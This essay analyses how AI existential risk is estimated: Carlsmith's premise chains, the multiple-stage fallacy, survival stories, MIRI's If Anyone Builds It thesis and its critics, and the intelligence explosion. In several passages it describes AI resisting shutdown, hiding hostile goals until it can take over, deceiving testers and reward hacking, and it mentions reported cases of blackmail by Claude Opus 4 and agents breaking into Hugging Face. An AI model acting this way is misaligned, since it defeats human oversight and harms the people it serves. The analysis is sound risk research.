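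Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% would raise the total above 10%. Raising the first two premises to 100% would bring it to 9.9%, so a person who became certain that companies will be able to build APS systems and will want to would almost double the forecast without becoming more pessimistic about alignment. This assumes the other four probabilities stay the same, but they might not. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, people will have less time to learn how to control them, which is a reason to raise the third probability as well.

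The wording of the premises matters as much as the numbers. A critic later mocked the second premise as giving only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Others pointed out that the premise is about *strong incentives* to build systems with all three APS properties, and that less strategically aware systems might be more competitive. One of them, who thought the chain was misleading for other reasons, still put this premise at only 90% to 95%. Raising it from 80% to 95% would raise the product from 5.1% to 6.1%.

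Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people for reviews, including Tarsney, Thorstad and Kokotajlo. The reviewers' totals differed by about a factor of a million, even with the same premises. A tenfold disagreement on each of the six premises is enough to produce that gap. Someone who gives each premise 90% gets a total of 53%, while someone who gives each 9% gets 0.00005%, though the second person may not find any single premise absurd.

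### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common objection to this method is that it makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy" about ten years ago. According to Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, Yudkowsky gives three causes. People don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about, so a long enough list can bring any overall probability close to zero.

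A well-known case is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the race into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and got about 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one upset can't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities.

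Ignoring earlier failures when estimating the chance of later ones can make the final probability far too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and disaster requires six things to go wrong. Each independently goes wrong 90% of the time if AI is hard to control, and 10% of the time if it is easy. Considered alone, each has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%, but the correct probability of disaster is 26.6%. Once one thing has gone wrong, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance that the next goes wrong rises to 82%. Someone who says 50% every time may sincerely believe that they are taking the earlier failures into account.

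Carlsmith raised all three worries himself. He answers that a short argument has the opposite problem, because it "risks hiding conjunctiveness", meaning that a single premise may implicitly require many things to be true at once. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its own parts, which it can't be. An experienced forecaster who joined the discussion said that splitting up geopolitical questions usually lowers his estimates, and that this helps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

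Rob Bensinger was the first to comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He thought the total was far too low, and guessed that the main difference between their methods was the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replied that people who disliked his total would mostly dislike his probabilities too. He asked for examples of power-seeking catastrophes that his premises missed, and doubted that the ones he had thought of made up more than about half of the risk. Even half would be a big concession, because it would bring the total to 10%, and he had allowed only an extra percentage point or two.

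To check his figures, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six premises. It ought to be higher than 5.1%, because the short version doesn't require strong incentives and so covers every catastrophe in the long version and possibly some others. The gap is small enough to ignore, and he warns that such differences are noise. But the agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, since he admits he had got used to thinking in terms of six.

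### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A more recent dispute is a good test of both arguments. In a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed five ways to avoid that outcome. Each probability in the table assumes that the ways above it have failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Risk that remains |
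|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training keeps them from being catastrophically misaligned | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog also knew about the fallacy and said he was assuming at each stage that the earlier ways out had failed. Harms replied that saying so isn't enough and went through the stages one by one.

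Harms is most convincing on the two alignment stages. By the third row, ordinary training has already failed, yet several of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism there rely on more of it, such as using reinforcement learning to give the AI better drives. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. That wouldn't change the total, because two independent 70% chances together give a 91% chance of success. But if the second 70% only repeats the evidence for the first, the merged stage should stay at 70%, and the total rises from 2.6% to 8.6%. The estimate therefore depends on whether there are methods that would probably work even if ordinary training had failed.

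Harms spent much of his reply attacking one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant current alignment methods in general, and Harms accepted that much of his criticism might therefore not apply. But this reading strengthens his complaint about repetition, because if the second row already includes everything developers do now, fewer methods are left for the third.

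On the near miss, Harms lists five things that have to happen: the AI does something scary, people notice, they join together to stop it, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about a third. Using that figure instead of 60% raises the total to 4.4%. Harms took the 80% from an illustration by Bentham's Bulldog and is partly teasing him, but his list is open to the same objection as any other chain, because governments that had just fought and beaten a dangerous AI would be much more likely than usual to ban the technology.

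The chain also leaves out some large risks. Bentham's Bulldog separately gives about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, which is about three times the 2.6% he gets from the chain. A reader who remembers only the 2.6% would badly underestimate how worried he is.

Harms would use just two stages. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a near miss frightened them, and if they do build it, things might be fine. This separates the if-then claim from the forecast. A global ban, which MIRI is campaigning for, would lower the forecast but would not be evidence that the technology is less dangerous. Regrouping the stages can't settle the argument, though. Given that somebody builds superintelligent agents, Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a risk of 2.9%, and Harms thinks that anyone below 5% on that condition is overconfident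 or uninformed. Most of the difference between them comes from the 91% chance Bentham's Bulldog gives to alignment working. If it were 50%, and everything else in the table stayed the same, the total would be 14.4%. Harms calls faith in training the least tractable part of their disagreement.

### Counting ways to survive

Bentham's Bulldog had in effect turned Carlsmith's chain around, by asking at each stage what might save people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do this more systematically. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

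- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy humanity.

They compare these to four slices of Swiss cheese. Disaster happens only if something gets through the holes in all four, so they multiply the chance that each slice fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the probability of disaster is 6.25%. If each is 90%, it is 66%, and if each is 10%, it is 0.01%.

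Cappelen and colleagues think each of these stories faces serious difficulties, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would have to think that, if neither happens, alignment and oversight have a combined chance of more than 75% to get the risk below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues' estimate isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because they consider the next few thousand years and he stopped at 2070. They also don't count it as a catastrophe if AI takes political control but leaves people free to run their own lives, whereas he might.

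Suppose two people know nothing about AI and assign 50% to every step. The first considers six steps to disaster and gets 1.6%. The second considers four safeguards that could each fail and gets 6.25%, which is four times as high only because there are two fewer numbers to multiply. Both could be committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since in both cases disaster requires every step to go badly. In the earlier example, where AI is either hard or easy to control, the correct probability that all four safeguards fail would be 32.8%.

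Someone could also list six things that all have to go *right* for humanity to survive. If each has a 50% chance, the probability of survival is 1.6% and the probability of disaster is 98.4%. Similarly, one reviewer of Carlsmith's report thought that its framing, in which people merely have to avoid a catastrophe, leads to lower estimates than asking how they could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

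The choice depends partly on whether any one safeguard is enough. If it is, multiplying their probabilities of failure is correct. But a safeguard may need several things to go right. For alignment to save people, somebody has to find a method that works, find it in time, and get every developer of dangerous AI to use it. If each step has an 80% chance, alignment succeeds 51% of the time. Carlsmith's point about hidden assumptions therefore applies to survival stories too, and a casual estimate of 50% for alignment may be more optimistic than it sounds.

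Splitting a risk into years can mislead too. Harms imagines somebody who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which sounds cautious but implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. Cappelen and colleagues argue similarly about oversight, saying that even small risks build up over thousands of years. That is true if the risk stays roughly constant. If it started at 1% a year and fell by a tenth every year, the total would never reach 10%. They reply that new capabilities will keep creating dangerous periods before safety methods catch up. They may well be right, but this is a forecast about technology and needs its own evidence.

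The survival framing also requires optimists to explain why humanity would survive. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes it as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what might save us. This is useful for optimists who have only criticized other people's disaster stories. But it can't supply the probabilities, and one side's failure to prove its case doesn't show that the other side is right.

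### What 50% means when nobody knows

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines whether the 50% figures are a neutral choice for someone who has no idea whether a safeguard will work. Grossi notes that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which only works if that AI is aligned. If half of oversight's 50% chance of working depends on aligned AI, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If banning AI also counts as a way of overseeing it, and the 50% is split evenly between three methods, oversight's chance falls to about 17% and the total risk rises to 10.4%.

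Cappelen and colleagues could answer that their 50% for oversight was already meant to account for the failure of alignment, and they would technically be right. But someone who starts from ignorance is unlikely to have made that adjustment, and Grossi's correction is the updating that Yudkowsky says people forget to do.

Grossi then lowers the estimate by adding survival stories that nobody has thought of yet. Giving them a combined 50% chance halves the original figure to 3.1%. Counting them as four separate stories, at 50% each, lowers it to 0.39%. Assigning 50% out of ignorance has now given answers from 0.39% to 10.4%, a 27-fold range that depends on how somebody happened to divide up the possibilities, so it is hard to see 50% as neutral.

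Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, recommends estimating the risk both from a list of routes to disaster and from a list of ways to survive, then checking the two estimates against each other. The first list will probably miss some routes, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. The second will also miss some ways to survive, so it gives an upper bound. His example of an omitted way to survive is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to people, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong.

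Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You consider whether he might be ill, prefer another party or lose his babysitter. He might stay away for some other reason, but he probably won't. The comparison is less persuasive because people have far more experience with parties than with surviving superintelligence.

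Dung's check is still worth doing. Giving each survival story an even chance yields 6.25%, which is above Carlsmith's original 5% but below his later figure of more than 10%. Nobody can consistently accept both the later figure and the even chances, unless they explain the difference by what counts as a catastrophe. But the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them, and a lower bound calculated from inflated figures may be far too high.

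Another problem arises when people use these chains to choose a policy. Cappelen and colleagues point out that preventing an AI accident could also prevent the ban that would have followed it. Grossi worries, conversely, that a ban that eventually fails could leave people with outdated ways of overseeing AI. In either case, improving one safeguard changes the chances that another will work, so raising only one number in the chain gives the wrong answer.

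### Distributions instead of single numbers

All these chains use a single number for each step, although nobody knows any of the numbers to within ten percentage points. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates instead uses distributions, which give a range of possible values and how likely each is. Bates finds that this shifts the overall result toward low risk, given certain assumptions about how the risk is structured, and concludes that people should move toward the lower end of what they already believe.

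Suppose the true probability of each of six steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. In a typical one of the 64 combinations, three steps are at 10% and three at 90%, and the risk of disaster is only 0.07%. In one combination, all six are at 90%, and the risk is 53%. In most combinations, the risk is much lower than the 1.6% that comes from multiplying the six averages of 50%.

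However, the average risk over all 64 combinations is still exactly 1.6%, and more than half of it comes from the worst combination. If the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Someone who has to give one probability of disaster should therefore still say 1.6%. Replacing single numbers with distributions greatly lowers the typical risk, but it doesn't by itself lower the forecast if the original numbers were averages.

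The forecast depends heavily on the independence assumption. In the example where AI is either hard or easy to control, each step also has an even chance of being at 10% or 90%, but all six steps take the same value, and the forecast is 26.6%. Carlsmith tried drawing the probabilities of his premises at random from ranges, and warned that this misses some of the correlations between them.

Distributions are more useful for deciding what to investigate. Suppose researchers found that one of the six steps had a probability of 10%. If the steps are independent, the forecast would fall from 1.6% to 0.3%. If all six steps always have the same probability, the same finding would lower the forecast from 26.6% to one in a million.

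## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, has an if-then claim for a title. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, by Bentham's Bulldog, quotes the book's thesis, which is that if a company or group anywhere on the planet builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die.

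Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make no claim about a superintelligence built with very different methods. Adler points out in the review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they also don't argue that anyone will build superintelligence soon, that today's kind of language model will lead to it, or that it would follow any particular plan for killing people.

### The argument step by step

MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly. The table sorts its main claims by kind.

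| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| AI won't stay near the human level for long | Bridging claim |
| AI that can finish long, difficult projects will pursue goals persistently | Mechanistic claim |
| Present methods will give a superintelligence goals that nobody intended | Bridging claim |
| A superintelligence with such goals will have reasons to kill or disempower people | Mechanistic claim |
| It will be able to do so | Mechanistic claim |
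| Somebody will build superintelligence unless governments stop them | Forecast |

The title needs only the four claims in the middle, because it starts from a superintelligence that somebody has already built.

MIRI supports its claim that AI won't stay near the human level with examples such as AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. MIRI adds that once AI can do something at all, it very quickly becomes far better at it than people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* disputed this for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and someone defending the document agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". Computers took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs at chess to beating the world champion in 1997. The speed matters because a long period with AI near the human level would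 give people time to find out which safety methods work.

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period and pursuing a goal are essentially the same thing. Large projects keep running into obstacles, so an AI can finish one only if it finds ways around them and doesn't give up. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. An AI like this would also treat people who want to shut it down or change its goal as obstacles. But Stockfish doesn't resist when someone closes the program, because that isn't part of chess. MIRI's conclusion requires an AI that takes the whole world into account and has a goal that extends beyond its current project. Shah doubts the second requirement.

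Most critics attack the claim about unintended goals. It relies partly on Yudkowsky's older point that a wrong goal can produce the right behavior throughout training. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms quotes an example from the book's online supplement in which an AI that learns to paint a barn red might end up caring about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors. MIRI also compares training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate nourishing food, which left people with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste stopped being a good guide to nourishment once people could make junk food.

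MIRI doubts that testing can reveal the problem, because an AI that couldn't yet take over would have a reason to behave well until it could. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the gap between "before" and "after", because engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so.

MIRI also thinks even a well-funded crash program would fail, because AI companies are too careless and too few experts can recognize a good solution. Part of its evidence is that in July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, then disbanded it ten months later. An optimist could reject this forecast about institutions and still accept everything MIRI says about how training works.

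MIRI argues that a superintelligence with unintended goals would have reasons to kill people without hating them. People use resources that it could use, and they might build a rival. They could also die from the heat and waste of its factories. To illustrate its abilities, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI first describes this as two hundred years of scientific progress, then concedes, much as Pinker argued, that experiments would slow progress down. If experiments made up just 1% of research time and didn't get any faster, a week would bring less than two years of progress, though even that might be enough to win a war. MIRI expects a superintelligence to shorten the delay by testing less and by working with tiny machines or microbes, which it could test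 quickly.

The forecast in the last row is much harder to defend than the title. MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near future. This is a default claim with its condition stated. Leaving aside other causes of extinction, the chance that somebody builds superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone, must be at least 0.9. If the two chances are equal, each has to be about 95%. Someone who fully accepts the title, but sees only a 50% chance that anyone will build superintelligence with present methods, should put the risk at 50%.

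In an online discussion, one defender of the forecast argued that something will probably happen eventually if it is possible, people are working toward it and nothing is holding it back. A critic pointed out that *surviving* superintelligence also fits this description, since physics allows it, many people are working toward it and nobody is trying to prevent it. MIRI would answer that the difficulty of alignment is holding it back. But that answer depends on the claim about unintended goals, so the general rule adds no support for the forecast.

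Yudkowsky has at times sounded as if he thought the outcome was settled. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", which is a forecast about what people will do. *The Problem*, by contrast, ends by arguing that a worldwide ban could prevent the catastrophe. Harms calls this position "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

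### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict that a superintelligence would kill everyone without knowing how it would do so. In a passage from the book's introduction that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they distinguish hard calls from easy ones. You almost certainly won't win the lottery, even though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go. Similarly, an amateur chess player can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make.

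Critics object that the distant future is usually harder to predict than the near future, just as the weather in ten days is harder to predict than the weather in three. In their view, someone who can't say what AI will be like in five years has no obvious basis for certainty about the eventual outcome. Defenders have answered with counterexamples such as radioactive decay. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2^−60, or about one in a billion billion.

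In each of these examples, the endpoint is easier to predict than the path because people know something that makes the details of the path irrelevant. Physicists have measured the half-life, the lottery's rules fix the odds, and everyone has seen ice melt. Ignorance of the path is no reason by itself to expect any particular end. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people, so an AI would probably end up with a bad one. This is another counting argument, and it works only if training picks goals roughly as a lottery picks numbers. The chess example assumes an opponent that wants to win a game that only one side can win. If an AI had such a goal, its skill would be a good reason to expect people to lose, but we can't infer the goal from the skill.

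Even an easy call depends on conditions. The ice in a glass will melt unless someone moves the glass to a freezer in time, and MIRI wants governments to intervene in AI development in roughly the same way.

Good predictions of an endpoint usually come with at least rough predictions about the path to it. Climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070, though they don't predict the weather on a particular day. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say where it will be next month. So it is fair to ask what MIRI expects of AI that isn't yet superintelligent.

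### The charge that nobody can test the theory

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of how training shapes AI is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions only about superintelligence.

The three co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work with AI, and their essay begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." The ban that MIRI proposes could put Mechanize out of business. This commercial interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims wrong.

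Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence. They want evidence from existing systems, and they think it counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone, on the ground that many motives could explain the cookies.

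The comparison leaves out the reason for doubt, which is that the AI was trained to act friendly. Cookies are evidence of kindness partly because nobody has to bring them. If the company fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of kindness, though still no evidence of poison. Similarly, training makes an AI's friendly behavior weaker evidence of kindness without making hostility likely.

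The charge that the theory predicts nothing about today's AI also conflicts with the rest of the essay. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people catch AI plotting, and they count the lack of such cases against it.

The same constraint applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. Their online supplement lists six kinds of bad behavior that they think fit a theory of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's chatbot Grok. Suppose behavior like this has a 90% chance of appearing if their theory is true and a 60% chance if a rival theory is true. Someone who found the two theories equally likely should become 60% confident in the first after seeing the behavior, but should have dropped to 20% if it hadn't appeared. Anyone who would have stayed just as confident without these examples can't use them as support.

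Barnett and colleagues think the examples of antisemitism and blackmail support the opposite conclusion, because both are distinctly human. A reader of the version they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum called the word "alien" a red herring, arguing that a person who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because other people don't share all of that person's preferences.

*The Problem* does contain predictions about AI short of superintelligence. MIRI expects AI to appear more goal-oriented as it gets better at long tasks, and to get better at deception as it becomes more capable. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong, but both look reasonable so far. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were persistent, as MIRI expects. But the incident also fits what Barnett and colleagues expected. They had listed reward hacking (getting a high score without doing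 the task as intended) among the most plausible future risks, and the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Neither prediction tests whether a superintelligence's goals would differ so much from what developers intended that it would kill everyone.

Another reader rejected the demand for evidence, arguing that the worrying behavior might not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument is still an argument. This is a good defense of the mechanistic claims, since we don't need an experiment to know that an AI can't finish its project after someone shuts it down. But we can't determine by logic alone which goals current methods produce, because that is an empirical question about real networks.

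Barnett and colleagues also give a reason to expect training to work better than evolution did. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, since someone who grows up among people who all think it is wrong to lend money at interest will probably think so too. This is a good argument against relying on evolution as a guide, but a child, unlike a network, starts with a human brain.

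Finally, Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp gap between AI that is too weak to take over and AI that can. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, but it can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you enslave dragons, it doesn't matter much how slowly they grow up, because they will roast you once they're grown. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how they would behave. Slow progress certainly gives people more attempts. The main question is whether problems would show up during the middle stage, or whether an AI that intends to take over would hide them until it could win.

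### How confident to be in the claim

Bentham's Bulldog criticized the book as overconfident. Harms replies that Bentham's Bulldog misunderstands its thesis, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. He says the book doesn't argue for the separate thesis that people should be more than 90% sure of this. He also thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake, because no single book on a wild and controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident.

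He separates the title from two other claims in the book: that humanity could plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods.

Harms is right that an if-then claim can be true even if the evidence for it is weak. A reader who ends up thinking the claim is 30% likely hasn't refuted it. But Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim about how confident to be, because they call their thesis an easy call and compare it to predicting that ice will melt.

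Sympathetic readers often soften the thesis. *Book Review* restates it as "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies." AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls loss of control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. If one superintelligence built with present methods left people alive, the original thesis would be false, but both softer versions could still be true.

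The case for action needs much less confidence than the title expresses. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk at 2.6% and still thought the world should do far more to prevent it. Whether a given risk justifies a worldwide ban also depends on the ban's downsides and whether it would work.

### What MIRI predicted about human values

The book's thesis is about superintelligence built using "anything remotely like current techniques". This condition is loose enough that if somebody builds a superintelligence and everyone survives, people will disagree about whether the builders met it. A dispute about MIRI's older arguments shows how this can happen.

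In October 2023, two years before the Mechanize essay, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. MIRI's researchers had often illustrated the danger of AI with machines that take instructions too literally. In a parable by Yudkowsky, you try to rescue your mother from a building by wishing her farther from its center, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said, "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic."

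Because GPT-4 generally did what people meant, some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong to think that machines would fail to understand human values. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered that they had never thought this. They said that a superintelligence would understand human values perfectly well, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

Barnett accepted this and made a narrower argument. He said that between an AI understanding human values and caring about them, someone has to specify those values in a form that people can use. An AI that understands them might lie or stay silent, so its understanding alone doesn't let anyone look up how good an outcome is. GPT-4 would say which outcomes were good or bad, and Barnett thought it was approaching the reliability of an average person. MIRI had treated specifying values as difficult, and Soares wrote in 2016 that safely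 extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

| Claim | Did MIRI make it? | What GPT-4 showed |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence won't understand human values | No, and Barnett agrees | Nothing about MIRI's views |
| Specifying human values in a usable form will be hard | Yes, according to Barnett | It was easier than expected, at roughly the level of ordinary human judgment |
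| Making a powerful AI care about human values will be hard | Yes | Little, because a model can behave well for several reasons |

MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports both sides. It says that an AI smart enough to work out what people intend must also be built to pursue it, and compares this to people who know why natural selection made sex pleasurable and use contraceptives anyway. MIRI was therefore distinguishing between understanding and caring years before GPT-4 came out. But the agenda also calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. It suggests that machines could learn values from data instead, as they learn to recognize cats. That is close to what happened, and it went better than Soares's remark would suggest.

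Much of the dispute is about an unstated condition. One reader, looking back on Barnett's post, recalled that people in 2007 knew a superintelligence could work out human values but expected it to kill everyone before they could use the answer. The underlying claim is that if nothing short of a superintelligence can understand human values, people can't safely use a machine's understanding to specify them. That claim may well be true, but GPT-4 showed that its condition is false. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early.

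Defenders of MIRI can appeal to a different condition, that a description of human values must still work when a far more powerful system optimizes for it. A description good enough for a chatbot may fail that condition, as reward models do under heavy optimization. Barnett anticipated a demand for better-than-human moral judgment and called it inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays, which had described the problem as capturing the judgments a person would make. He has a point about the essays, but the worry about powerful optimization could still be correct.

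Barnett's claim changed as well. A year later he regretted his careless wording and restated one of his main ideas: language models usually act on what users mean and don't follow instructions to a literal extreme. This concerns how AI behaves, whereas the original post was mainly about whether people could specify values. Another reader wrote that the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress".

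Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid a repeat of this dispute by saying now how different from current methods a method would have to be to fall outside their thesis. Otherwise, if someone builds a safe superintelligence, critics will say it refutes the thesis, and defenders will say the thesis didn't cover the method used.

### A newcomer's view

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI, and that he avoided the subject of AI risk because he feared it would bring him moral responsibilities. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and given up mathematical research to work on AI safety, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

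He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than reviews had led him to expect. He thinks of the debate as layers, with the objections that first occur to people at the bottom, the usual answers above them, then replies to those answers, and so on. His own objections had mostly come from the bottom layer. He suspects this is largely why a three-hour conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025 was never released.

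His main argument at the time was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. MIRI answers that an AI can pursue a goal without desires or emotions, as Stockfish pursues checkmate. This is a good answer, but it supports only the claim that capable AI will pursue goals. Someone who accepts it still has to decide whether present methods will produce the wrong goals.

Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He thinks the stakes justify more work, and notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, and how hard that would be depends on how large the risk is. Mathematicians would have to remove one part in 300 of the risk if it is 30%, which Gowers says isn't an extreme view in some circles, but a tenth of it if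 it is 1%.

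## The intelligence explosion

MIRI expects AI to move quickly past the human level. People often expect this because they think AI will take over the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion* (rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors), and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

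Good's argument is an if-then claim, but he and others also attached dates to it. Two of the forecasts that Chalmers (2010) collects in *The Singularity* have failed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky wrote in a 1996 article, which he later marked obsolete, that the explosion would come by 2021. These failures are not evidence against the if-then claim, because nobody had built a machine that met its condition.

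### Chalmers and "absent defeaters"

Chalmers restated Good's argument as three premises. The first is that AI at least as intelligent as an average person will arrive before long. The second is that if it does, AI more intelligent than any person, which he calls AI+, will follow soon after. The third is that if AI+ arrives, it will soon be followed by AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

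Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A critic who heard him present it took this to mean "absent anything that may get in the way" (Rationally Speaking, 2009). On that reading the argument is empty, because one could equally claim that world peace will arrive unless something stops it.

Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a ban on the research, or an AI+ that preferred not to build its successor. He points out that if he had counted anything that prevents superintelligence, his conclusion would be nearly trivial. On his definition, the argument can fail even without defeaters, because AI+ might have money, chips and encouragement and still not be intelligent enough to design something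 much better than itself. The clause about defeaters makes the argument more careful, but a forecast would have to add the probability of a defeater. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or AI systems would choose not to continue.

Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line is blurry between circumstances that keep a system from using a capacity (defeaters) and circumstances that mean it never had the capacity, and he gives limited resources as an example that could be either. He thought this wouldn't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal now because people who disagree about AI improving AI disagree largely about whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold it back. A stall for lack of chips leaves the argument unaffected if the shortage is a defeater, but refutes the third premise if the shortage means that the AI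 lacked the capacity. A defender could remove the ambiguity by specifying an amount of computing power in the condition.

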